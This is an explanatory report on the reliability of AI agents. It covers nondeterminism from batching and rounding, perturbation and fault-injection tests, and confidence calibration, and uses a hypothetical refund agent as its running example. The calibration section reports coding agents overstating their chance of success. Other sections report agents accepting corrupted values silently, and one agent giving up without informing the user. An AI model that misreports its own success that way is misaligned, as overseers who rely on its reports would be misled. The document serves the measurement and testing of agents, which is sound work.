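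Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so greedy decoding chose different words. Every later token then depends on different preceding text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Llama model's outputs with and without batching. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost no tokens matched at the same position.

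To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so the number of distinct answers overstates how much the content varied. For an agent, though, a harmless change in wording can matter later in the run, as it did in the two attempts at the Django bug.

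### The price of identical output

The remedy is to make the GPU's low-level programs, called kernels, add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers normally, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improving one kernel.

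Later measurements found larger slowdowns. On the server software that Gond and colleagues tested, a single request for deterministic output slowed every request in its batch, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* reports throughput losses of up to 74%, at which point a provider would need almost four times as many machines to serve the same customers.

Both teams propose methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then recompute blocks of tokens in batches of a fixed size and return to the last matching token if anything differs. More than half of requests need no correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. *CoRun* processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a constant size with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels, but it can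 be slower when few requests are active, so it suits large test runs better than a refund desk with little traffic. Its guarantee also lapses if the hardware, the software version or the number of GPUs sharing the model changes.

A company that rents a model over the internet can't install any of this and depends on what the provider offers. It could instead run an open model on its own machine, one request at a time. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, all 20 outputs were identical in each of twelve tests with greedy decoding. When other traffic shared the machine, four of the twelve tests produced more than one output.

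### When rounding changes the answer

Yuan and colleagues tested whether rounding affects accuracy as well as wording. They ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a small reasoning model, meaning it writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of the two models that don't write long working varied by less than two points.

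The 9-point figure comes from a short test, where scores can swing widely when a moderate number of answers change. For comparison, the percentage of heads in thirty fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Rounding can therefore change whether the model solves a particular problem while barely changing its average over a large set. At the refund shop, rounding is unlikely to change the daily total of mistakes much, but it may change which customers they affect.

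Higher precision almost removes the problem. On MATH500, over 90% of answers differed somewhere across the setups in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32, a 32-bit format. FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed, and memory use was 34% lower than with FP32. Yuan and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the effect on frontier models may differ.

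### Repeating tasks on a desktop computer

Agents' results also vary for further reasons, because their environment responds to their actions. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied these sources of variation in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use a desktop computer to browse the web, edit files and operate ordinary programs, and ran GPT-5 with the Agent S3 scaffold ten times on each task. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) but all ten times on only about 36% (pass^10). It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of tasks.

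The team first tried to remove the model's randomness by using temperature zero to address sampling and batch-invariant kernels to address batch-dependent rounding. In a second version, each model also wrote one plan per task and followed it on every run. They tested this on three smaller open models, since GPT-5's interface, for example, requires a temperature of 1. The table gives pass^3 for each version.

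| Model | Normal | Deterministic | Deterministic, with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Running the models deterministically helped two of them and hurt the third, but it did not make any of them repeatable. If an agent behaved identically on every run, its pass^3, the share of tasks it completes three times in a row, would equal its success rate on a single run. Deterministic Qwen succeeded on 29.3% of single runs, but its pass^3 was only 16.6%. Something else must have differed between runs, most likely the desktop, where a window may open slightly later on one run than on another. A refund agent whose warehouse system sometimes responds slowly would face the same problem.

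### Unclear instructions

When an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent may follow one reading on one run and the other on the next. Suppose a shop's policy is to refund "the value of the returned item", and a customer returns a jacket that normally costs $60 but came in a bundle that reduced its price to $45. The agent could refund either amount and still comply with the policy. Lowering the temperature might make it choose the same amount each time, but not necessarily the amount the shop wants.

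Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested two ways of removing such ambiguity. In one, they rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the grading program would check. In the other, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry a failed task up to five times, with a simulated user explaining what was wrong. For comparison, they also ran retries in which the agent learned only that it had failed. The figures are again pass^3.

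| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, a clear instruction at the start helped slightly more than up to five blind retries. Explanations of what went wrong helped every model, especially Kimi. But the simulated user could draw on the grader's results, whereas few real customers know exactly where an agent went wrong. Retrying is also a poor option for actions that the shop can't undo, such as sending money.

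The gains in pass^3 came mostly from more frequent success, and less from steadier behaviour. The gap between success on a single run and pass^3 is a rough measure of unsteadiness. Clarification narrowed that gap from 9.0 to 5.8 points for Claude and from 12.2 to 10.5 for GPT-5, but widened it from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi, which began to succeed sometimes on tasks it used to fail every time.

The agent could also ask questions before it acts. According to *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of incompletely specified tasks, giving agents the information they ask for would raise success by an estimated 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would use more tokens. The rate at which agents asked questions varied about twice as much between scaffolds as between models. The shop may therefore get more clarifying questions by changing its scaffold than by switching models.

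### Changing plans

Even with a clear instruction, an agent may use a sound method on one run and a fragile one on the next. A refund agent might read the discount from the order record, or calculate it from the bundle's advertised price, which may have changed since the sale. Committing to a plan in advance doesn't help much if the plan uses the fragile method.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore built plans from experience. Starting with the clarified instructions, they ran each task several times, had a model compare what had worked and what had failed, gave the resulting plan to the agent for the next set of runs, and then repeated the process. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% and then 65.1%. Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then fell to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude often solves tasks by writing code,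 whose effects don't appear on screen, so the model comparing the runs missed part of what had happened.

The method used OSWorld's grades to tell good runs from bad ones and tested each plan on the task it came from. The results show that some agents can learn to repeat a familiar job more reliably, which is useful for a shop with a few recurring kinds of refund. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar requests. The shop would also need people to check which past refunds were right, since an agent following a plan drawn from wrongly approved refunds would keep repeating the mistake.

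### Testing the causes one at a time

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of this variation by changing one factor at a time. They checked whether each change moved the average score and whether it made scores vary less between runs of a benchmark. Their tasks included mathematics, coding, question answering and writing sonnets.

| Change | Average score | Variation between runs |
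|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0, 0.35 or 0.7 | Little change | No change |
| Clearer prompts and more reliable reading of answers | Rose | No change |
| Perfect scoring of intermediate steps | Rose | Fell |
| More reasoning effort | No consistent gain | No change |

The third change applies to methods that explore several partial solutions and use an evaluator to decide which to pursue. On Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, replacing the model's own rough evaluations with correct ones from a program made scores higher and steadier for all three methods tested. A noisy evaluator sends the search down different paths on different runs, so its errors carry into later steps. Results also varied less with larger models from the same family. More reasoning used more tokens but did not reliably improve accuracy or stability.

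The temperature experiment shows that lowering the temperature on a hosted model may not make its scores more consistent. It doesn't show how much variation would remain if the arithmetic were also fixed, because the team couldn't control the hosted models' batch sizes. The team describes temperature zero as fully deterministic token selection, but lists batching as a possible cause of the variation.

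The result for prompts and the gains from clarification on OSWorld seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. *ReasonBENCH* measured the spread of total scores, which can stay the same while agents become more reliable on individual tasks. Its improved prompts also mostly addressed answer format, whereas the OSWorld rewrites clarified what the agent was supposed to achieve.

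For a refund agent, ordinary software is the equivalent of a perfect evaluator. The shop can write a program that applies the return deadline and calculates the refund on a discounted bundle, and have the agent call it. The program always gives the same result for the same order, costs almost nothing to run, and leaves the agent to interpret the customer's message.

### A deterministic agent can be wrong every time

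Suppose the refund agent decides 800 of a day's 1,000 requests correctly in 95% of runs, and the other 200 correctly in only 20%. It makes 40 mistakes in the first group and 160 in the second, so it is right 80% of the time. The shop then makes the agent deterministic, so that for each request it always makes the decision it used to make more often. It now gets all 800 requests in the first group right and all 200 in the second wrong. It still makes 200 mistakes a day, which cost $10,000.

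The agent now resembles the one that overlooks bundles, and it is easy to manage only if someone finds out what the 200 requests have in common. Until then, the affected customers are worse off, because asking again used to give them a one-in-five chance of the right decision.

In experiments, agents often repeat the same mistake. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), agents answered 21 of 94 questions wrongly at least 80% of the time while mostly giving the same answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that agents were usually right overall when they followed nearly the same steps on every run, but on hard questions, graders marked 52 of 61 such cases wrong.

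The shop should therefore start with the policy. Stating which price to refund takes a little staff time and can make decisions both more accurate and more consistent. Moving fixed rules into software takes only slightly more effort. Lowering the temperature costs nothing where the provider allows it, but the shop should test the change first, given what happened with DeepSWE-preview and Qwen. Variation in plans is harder to remove, and trying to remove it can backfire, as it did with Claude. Exact arithmetic is the most expensive option, and its main benefit is that engineers can replay a disputed decision and see how the agent reached it. It guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, and two customers with the same claim will rarely write the same message.

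## Changes in wording, tools and surroundings

Customers with the same claim describe it in different words, and the systems an agent relies on may present the same facts in another format or fail to respond. Testers make such changes deliberately to find out whether an agent is robust to them. Researchers call this a perturbation test.

### Perturbing a refund request

The tester begins with a request whose right outcome is clear. Suppose a customer writes, "The lamp from order 8812 arrived cracked. Please refund me." The shop charged $38 for the lamp and delivered it 12 days ago, and its policy allows refunds for 30 days, so the agent should refund $38 once. The tester runs the agent on this request, changes one thing that should not affect the outcome, runs the agent again and compares the results.

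The simplest change is to the wording of the message. The message "hi lamp came broken, order 8812, money back pls" should also lead to one payment of $38. The tester can instead keep the message the same and change the order system's reply, for example by renaming the field "delivery_date" to "deliveredOn" or listing the price before the date.

Testers can also make a tool fail on purpose, a technique called fault injection. Software between the agent and its tools replaces some replies with a timeout, an error message or incomplete data. If the delivery record times out, the agent should try again, and if the record stays unavailable, it should pass the case to a person. The shop has to decide beforehand whether passing the case on counts as a success. A timeout from the payment tool is more dangerous, because the payment may have gone through before the connection failed. If it did, an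 agent that tries again would pay the customer twice, for a total of $76. The tester therefore has to check the payment records as well as the agent's decision.

### The robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues score each kind of change by dividing accuracy under perturbation by baseline accuracy, with a cap at 1:

robustness = min(accuracy under perturbation / baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90. Because the score is capped, an agent gets no credit for doing better on the changed requests. If the changes have no real effect, chance can therefore only lower its score.

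The ratio can make a costly change look trivial. If the refund agent's accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, the ratio is 0.98, but its mistakes rise from 10 to 30 a day and their cost rises from $500 to $1,500. An agent whose accuracy falls from 50% to 49% also has a ratio of 0.98, although its mistakes rise only from 500 to 510. The shop should look at the number of wrong decisions as well as the ratio.

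An unchanged average can also hide decisions that switched from right to wrong. Suppose the shop rewords 500 old requests and gets these results:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 420 | 30 |
| **Wrong before** | 30 | 20 |

Accuracy is 90% both times, so the ratio is 1, yet 60 decisions changed. If the 30 new mistakes mostly affect people who write in broken English, the shop has a problem that the ratio doesn't show. Some of the 60 changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the shop can check by running the original requests a second time. The rewording probably explains most of the 60 if only 10 decisions change in that second run, but very little if 55 do.

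### Business text in different forms

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (2026), Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow built this kind of check into their tests. They gave 11 models four office tasks: summarising support cases, summarising customer chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details into a form. The score is the percentage of cases in which a change left output quality the same, so improvements and declines can't cancel out. For most tasks, a model judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) assessed the quality.

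| Change | Average score | Points below baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt twice) | 94.3 | |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone or phrasing | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Format of the output | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Input in one language, output in another | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Prompt and output both in a new language | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Order of the prompt's parts | 76.3 | 18.0 |

On average, the most disruptive change was one that a shop's developers can make but its customers can't. The developers of a refund agent might move the policy below the customer's message in the prompt without thinking to test the change. The effects varied widely between models, however. GPT-5.2 scored 93.3 with no change and never fell below 89 in any category, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92.8 to 53.4 when the input and output languages differed. Ministral 3 8B, another small model, came third overall and scored 92 when it had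 to write in JSON, but only 58 in YAML, a similar data format. Even a model with a good overall score therefore needs to be tested in the format the shop uses.

These tasks involved only text, with no tools or actions. Bogavelli and colleagues had language experts check the translated instructions but not the translated case details, so poor translations may explain some of the loss in other languages.

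### The Princeton results for agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran perturbation tests on the same 15 models and two benchmarks as their consistency study. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also changed the format of the data and tools, for instance by turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" and placing the whole reply inside another record. In a third test, they injected faults into tool calls.

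Most models scored close to 1 for handling faults and format changes on τ-bench, the airline customer-service benchmark, and high on GAIA, the set of research questions. The models differed much more in how well they handled paraphrased tasks. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that in customer service only a few sequences of tool calls make sense, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different search.

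The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with changes in wording. They also warn that the changes they tested are only a small part of what agents meet in use, and leave out reorganised databases, new versions of a tool's interface and documents with a new layout.

The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, when a call triggers a fault, the test software retries it up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. In a run with ten tool calls, the agent would see at least one fault about 19% of the time. When the software returns a fault, it has not carried out the call, so the test never covers the case where a payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost. A shop that uses an agent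 for refunds would have to build its own test for that case.

### Harsher changes in professional work

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 that involve ordinary software applications. Each task had twelve altered versions, which removed, added or falsified information in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, notes from earlier work, or the descriptions of the tools. Average scores fell by 21.8% on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks, relative to the unaltered versions.

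These percentages overstate the lack of robustness, because a missing fact or a false instruction should matter. Xu and colleagues give the example of an outdated policy document that leads an agent to approve a refund the current rules forbid. A new employee with the same document would make the same mistake. Irrelevant additions are a fairer test, and among the five models with detailed results, they hurt performance on the professional tasks more than missing or false information did. For example, a refund agent could make a mistake because the customer's file contains a long complaint about another order.

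Scores on unaltered tasks poorly predicted how models did once the tasks were changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest starting score on the professional tasks, 88, but fell to 47, which put it seventh. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both started at 64, but Hunyuan-3-High lost 16% and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43%. Each starting score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so a lucky run could exaggerate a model's loss, though luck alone is unlikely to explain a 41-point fall.

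False tool descriptions seem to be especially harmful. For Hunyuan-3-High, removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered success by about 5 percentage points, while making a tool's description false lowered it by 21. The groups were small (the difference is between a net loss of one task and a net loss of four), but Xu and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A call to a missing tool fails visibly, whereas a tool with a false description still runs without an error. If the refund agent's instructions say that a tool returns the price the customer paid, but it returns the list price, the agent will refund too much on every discounted order.

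Agents also rarely noticed that anything was wrong. Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be mistaken. In 13, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. One agent stated the problem clearly but then gave up without asking the user or checking the source. Since the team ran each version only once, some of these runs might have failed without any alteration.

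Alterations can also increase token use even when the agent succeeds. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after an alteration. A few very long runs accounted for the increase, and the typical run used about as many tokens as before.

### Right on every variant

One measure in Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, is stricter than accuracy on a single try because it requires a model to be right across repeated attempts and close variants. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. For example, one question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest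 on the stricter measure, with 92.4%, and the weakest scored 18.6%.

The best five models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on that measure. Most of this fall would occur even if wording had no effect, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four questions, with independent mistakes, gets all four right only 89% of the time. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the models are sensitive to wording. To isolate the effect of the variations, a tester would compare four attempts at one question with one attempt at each of four variants.

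The family score does show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose the refund shop tests 125 of its rules with four requests each, and the agent gets 485 of the 500 requests (97%) right. If the 15 mistakes fall under 15 different rules, the agent applies 88% of the rules correctly every time, and the mistakes look like scattered slips. If they all fall under four rules, the agent applies 97% of the rules correctly every time, and the shop can send requests under those four to a person, as it did with bundle returns.

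Visual questions produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions. A shop whose agent judges damage from customers' photographs should therefore vary the photographs as well as the messages when testing it. The exam tests only the model inside an agent, not the scaffold.

### Paraphrases that change the question

A perturbation test relies on the right outcome staying the same, but a paraphrase can change it. Suppose a customer writes that one of four cups arrived broken, and the paraphrase is "The cups arrived broken." The right refund rises from $12 to $48, so a test that still counts only $12 as correct will mark a $48 refund as wrong.

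Some of the Princeton paraphrases change the task as well as the wording. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In the airline example, the original customer doesn't want travel insurance, but the paraphrase has the customer skipping add-ons in general. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the meaning, but the filter applied afterwards removed only formatting debris and variations under ten characters, so it would not have caught either change. An agent's score on the paraphrases may therefore be low partly because some are bad, or high because some are easier than the originals.

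*perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 standard text changes, includes a program that measures how well each change preserves meaning. The program exposed two defects in the catalogue's own code. The shop can run a similar check by having staff who haven't seen the original requests decide the reworded ones, then dropping any pair in which the original and reworded requests have different right outcomes.

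Typos are safer to test than paraphrases, as long as they don't fall in an order number or an amount, and they may do more harm. *Brittlebench* (2026) found, on multiple-choice tests, that surface changes such as typos and odd spacing hurt models more than paraphrases did, and that leading commercial models were about as vulnerable as open ones. The hurried style in the Princeton tests mixes typos with rewording, so its scores can't separate their effects.

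### Changes nobody thought to simulate

Testers can only make changes they have thought of, and they usually test them one at a time. Bogavelli and colleagues note that real users combine them, for example in a misspelled message in another language with unusual formatting. An agent that handles each of these alone may fail when all three occur together. Six possible changes produce 57 combinations of two or more, too many for most teams to test by hand. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard recommends benchmarks that generate their own variations by renaming fields, reordering replies and injecting faults, which would make testing combinations practical.

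Past messages help test changes in wording, because they contain variations that testers wouldn't invent. The shop could take 300 real messages about damaged goods, have staff decide each one, and see whether the agent does worse on the unusually worded ones. Past messages won't help test how the agent handles a tool that starts to behave differently. Suppose the warehouse team changes the "price" field so that it no longer includes sales tax. The name and format stay the same, so an agent that passed every format test will now consistently underpay customers.

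## Whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A shop can't test its refund agent against every change in advance, but it can limit the damage by having the agent defer requests to a person when its confidence is low and decide the rest alone. This works only if the agent tends to be less confident on the requests it would get wrong.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is, which requires one short extra call. After each run, Rabanser and colleagues gave the model the full record of the conversation and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, prompting it to consider, for example, whether it had run into errors or completed every step. They describe this as the only method available to people who use frontier models through standard interfaces, which hide the models' internal calculations.

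Anyone can estimate an agent's confidence by running it several times on the same request. The shop could run each request five times without letting the agent pay, and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence. If four of the five runs lead to the same decision, the confidence is 80%. At 10 cents a run, the four extra runs per request would add $400 a day. This method also misses any mistake that the agent makes every time, as the bundle-blind agent does.

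Some providers also return the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which studies when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, notes that such signals need no extra generation, whereas checking agreement between runs does. But a token probability measures how predictable the wording was, so it can be high even when the agent makes a wrong decision, such as refusing a valid claim.

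The shop could instead train a separate predictor on past runs whose outcomes it knows. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reduce each run to 48 numbers, such as how token probabilities change from step to step, and fit a simple statistical model to them. The simple model had lower and steadier errors than more complex predictors on sets of 100 to 400 labelled runs. Labelling 400 refund decisions at $4 each would cost the shop $1,600, and it might have to pay again after changing the agent's model.

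### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose two agents decide the same ten requests, and both get the first eight right and the last two wrong.

| Requests | Decision | Flat agent's confidence | Sorting agent's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Right | 80% | 90% |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | 80% | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an agent's confidence is from its actual success rate. The tester groups decisions into bins by confidence (Princeton HAL uses ten equal-width bins) and finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct decisions in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin. The flat agent's decisions all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. The sorting agent's ECE is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

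The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The flat agent scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the sorting agent scores a perfect 1.

The flat agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings can't help the shop find its mistakes, because no threshold separates them from its other decisions. The sorting agent is less well calibrated, but the shop could catch both of its mistakes by reviewing every request it rates below 50%.

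The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The flat agent scores 0.16 and the sorting agent 0.04. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the stated confidence is *c*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

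The last term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so an agent can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The term *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* approaches 1, so a more accurate agent gets a better Brier score even if its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 95% scores about 0.05.

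### When to decide and when to defer

If reviewers are perfect, a refund decision is worth reviewing when the chance of a mistake is above 4/50, or 8%. The agent should therefore decide alone when its chance of being right is above 92%.

The rule depends on the agent's true chance of being right, but the shop has only the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent gives 600 of the day's requests a confidence of 95% and defers the other 400 for review. If the 95% were accurate, the agent would make 30 mistakes on the 600, costing $1,500, while reviewing all 600 would cost $2,400. If the agent is actually right on only 85% of them, it makes 90 mistakes, costing $4,500. Reviewing the deferred requests adds $1,600, bringing the day's cost to $6,100, while reviewing everything would have cost $4,000. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the agent gave those 600 requests a confidence of 90% but was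 right on 97% of them, the shop would spend $2,400 on reviews to avoid $900 of mistakes.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share *e* of deferred requests wrong, each deferral costs 4 + 50*e* dollars and the threshold falls to 0.92 − *e*. With a 3% error rate, a deferral costs $5.50 and the agent should decide alone when it is more than 89% likely to be right. Reviewers may do worse, because they get the hard requests. If they get 10% of bundle returns wrong, the agent should decide a bundle return itself when it is more than 82% likely to be right.

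### Deciding fewer cases with fewer mistakes

Researchers use the term selective prediction for letting a model answer only when its confidence is high enough. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the cases the model decides, but also lowers its coverage, the share of cases it decides. Suppose a well-calibrated refund agent gives 500 requests a confidence of 99%, 250 a confidence of 96%, 150 a confidence of 90% and 100 a confidence of 60%. With perfect reviewers, the shop has these options:

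| Agent decides alone from | Coverage | Wrong among those it decides | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 1.0% | $2,250 |
| 96% | 75% | 2.0% | $1,750 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.3% | $1,900 |
| 60% | 100% | 7.0% | $3,500 |

Following the 92% rule is the cheapest option. The third row costs more because the 150 requests it adds have a 10% error rate, above the 8% at which review pays. Letting the agent decide them costs $750 in mistakes, while reviewing them would cost $600. A manager who looked only at average error rates might still choose the third row, since its average is 3.3%.

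This agent is right 93% of the time overall. If it had the same accuracy but couldn't tell which decisions it was more likely to get wrong, it would have to make all of them or none, and the cheaper option would cost $3,500 a day. Sorting decisions well by how likely the agent is to be wrong halves that cost, with no change in its accuracy.

### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are clearly better calibrated than earlier ones, and that Claude models are generally the best calibrated. Discrimination has mostly improved on τ-bench, the airline customer-service tasks. It has stalled on GAIA, the open-ended research questions, and has got worse there in some of the newest models.

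The table below covers the airline tasks, using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* profile and the matching profiles for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with scores converted back to errors. The last column gives the Brier score each agent would have received if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence every time.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
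|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.5 is much better than GPT-5.2 on every measure, but its Brier score is only about as good as it would be if the model reported 79.5% confidence on every run. About half of the improvement since GPT-5.2 comes from being right more often. The rise in AUROC is uncertain because GPT-5.5 failed only about 16 runs, and changing its confidence on a few of them would change the score noticeably.

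Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether each agent's accuracy rose when they left out the tasks it was least confident about. On τ-bench, this worked no better than leaving out tasks at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models showed some ability to identify the tasks they were likely to get wrong. The τ-bench results fit poorly with the claim that discrimination is improving on that benchmark, so a shop with a similar agent should test whether the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures on the shop's own requests before relying on it.

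On GAIA, agents with very different calibration can be about equally good at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. In Princeton HAL's table, the least accurate agent has an ECE of 0.62 and GPT-5.5 has 0.12, but their AUROCs are 0.73 and 0.76. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, has an AUROC of 0.57. A weak agent fails many obviously hard questions, whereas a strong agent's remaining failures may be the hardest to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that results also differ between benchmarks because the simulated airline customer reacts to what the agent does, which gives the agent a hint about whether it has succeeded, while the open web offers no such hint.

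### Wrong answer keys

An agent can look overconfident because the answer key is wrong. According to Princeton HAL, some answer keys in the original τ-bench contained wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that correctly and confidently refused to cancel would have received a failing grade and a worse calibration score.

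The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* profile reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on all 50 tasks. On the 26 tasks without known errors, the leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* profile reports an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.75. Wrong answer keys probably don't explain the whole difference, because the team also removed tasks with ambiguous instructions, on which an agent should be less confident.

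The refund shop is vulnerable to the same problem because its threshold is close to 100%. If an agent is right on 97% of a group of requests, but staff have recorded the wrong answer for 5% of them, its measured accuracy is 92.3%. The shop would conclude that the agent was overconfident and barely good enough to act alone. Before adjusting the threshold, the shop should recheck the cases in which the agent was confident but disagreed with the records.

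### Confidence in longer tasks

Coding agents have been badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of late 2025 on a sample of 100 hard software tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the coding agent's chance of success, either before the coding agent started or after inspecting the finished code.

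| | Actual success | Estimate after inspection | AUROC before starting | AUROC after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, estimates made with less information separated successes from failures slightly better, though none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the inspecting agent more confident. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% beforehand to 82% after inspection, but the code failed. In most GPT and Claude runs, confidence fell as work progressed, but by about the same amount in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

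Telling the inspecting agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of an inspection from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence almost equally on working and broken code, so the agent got no better at telling them apart. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered confidence more on broken code, which suggests that it did help them tell the two apart, but the sample is too small to be sure. Rescaling lowered GPT's ECE further, to 0.01, without the instruction. In rescaling, the tester fits a curve to past results that converts each stated confidence into the success rate that went with it.

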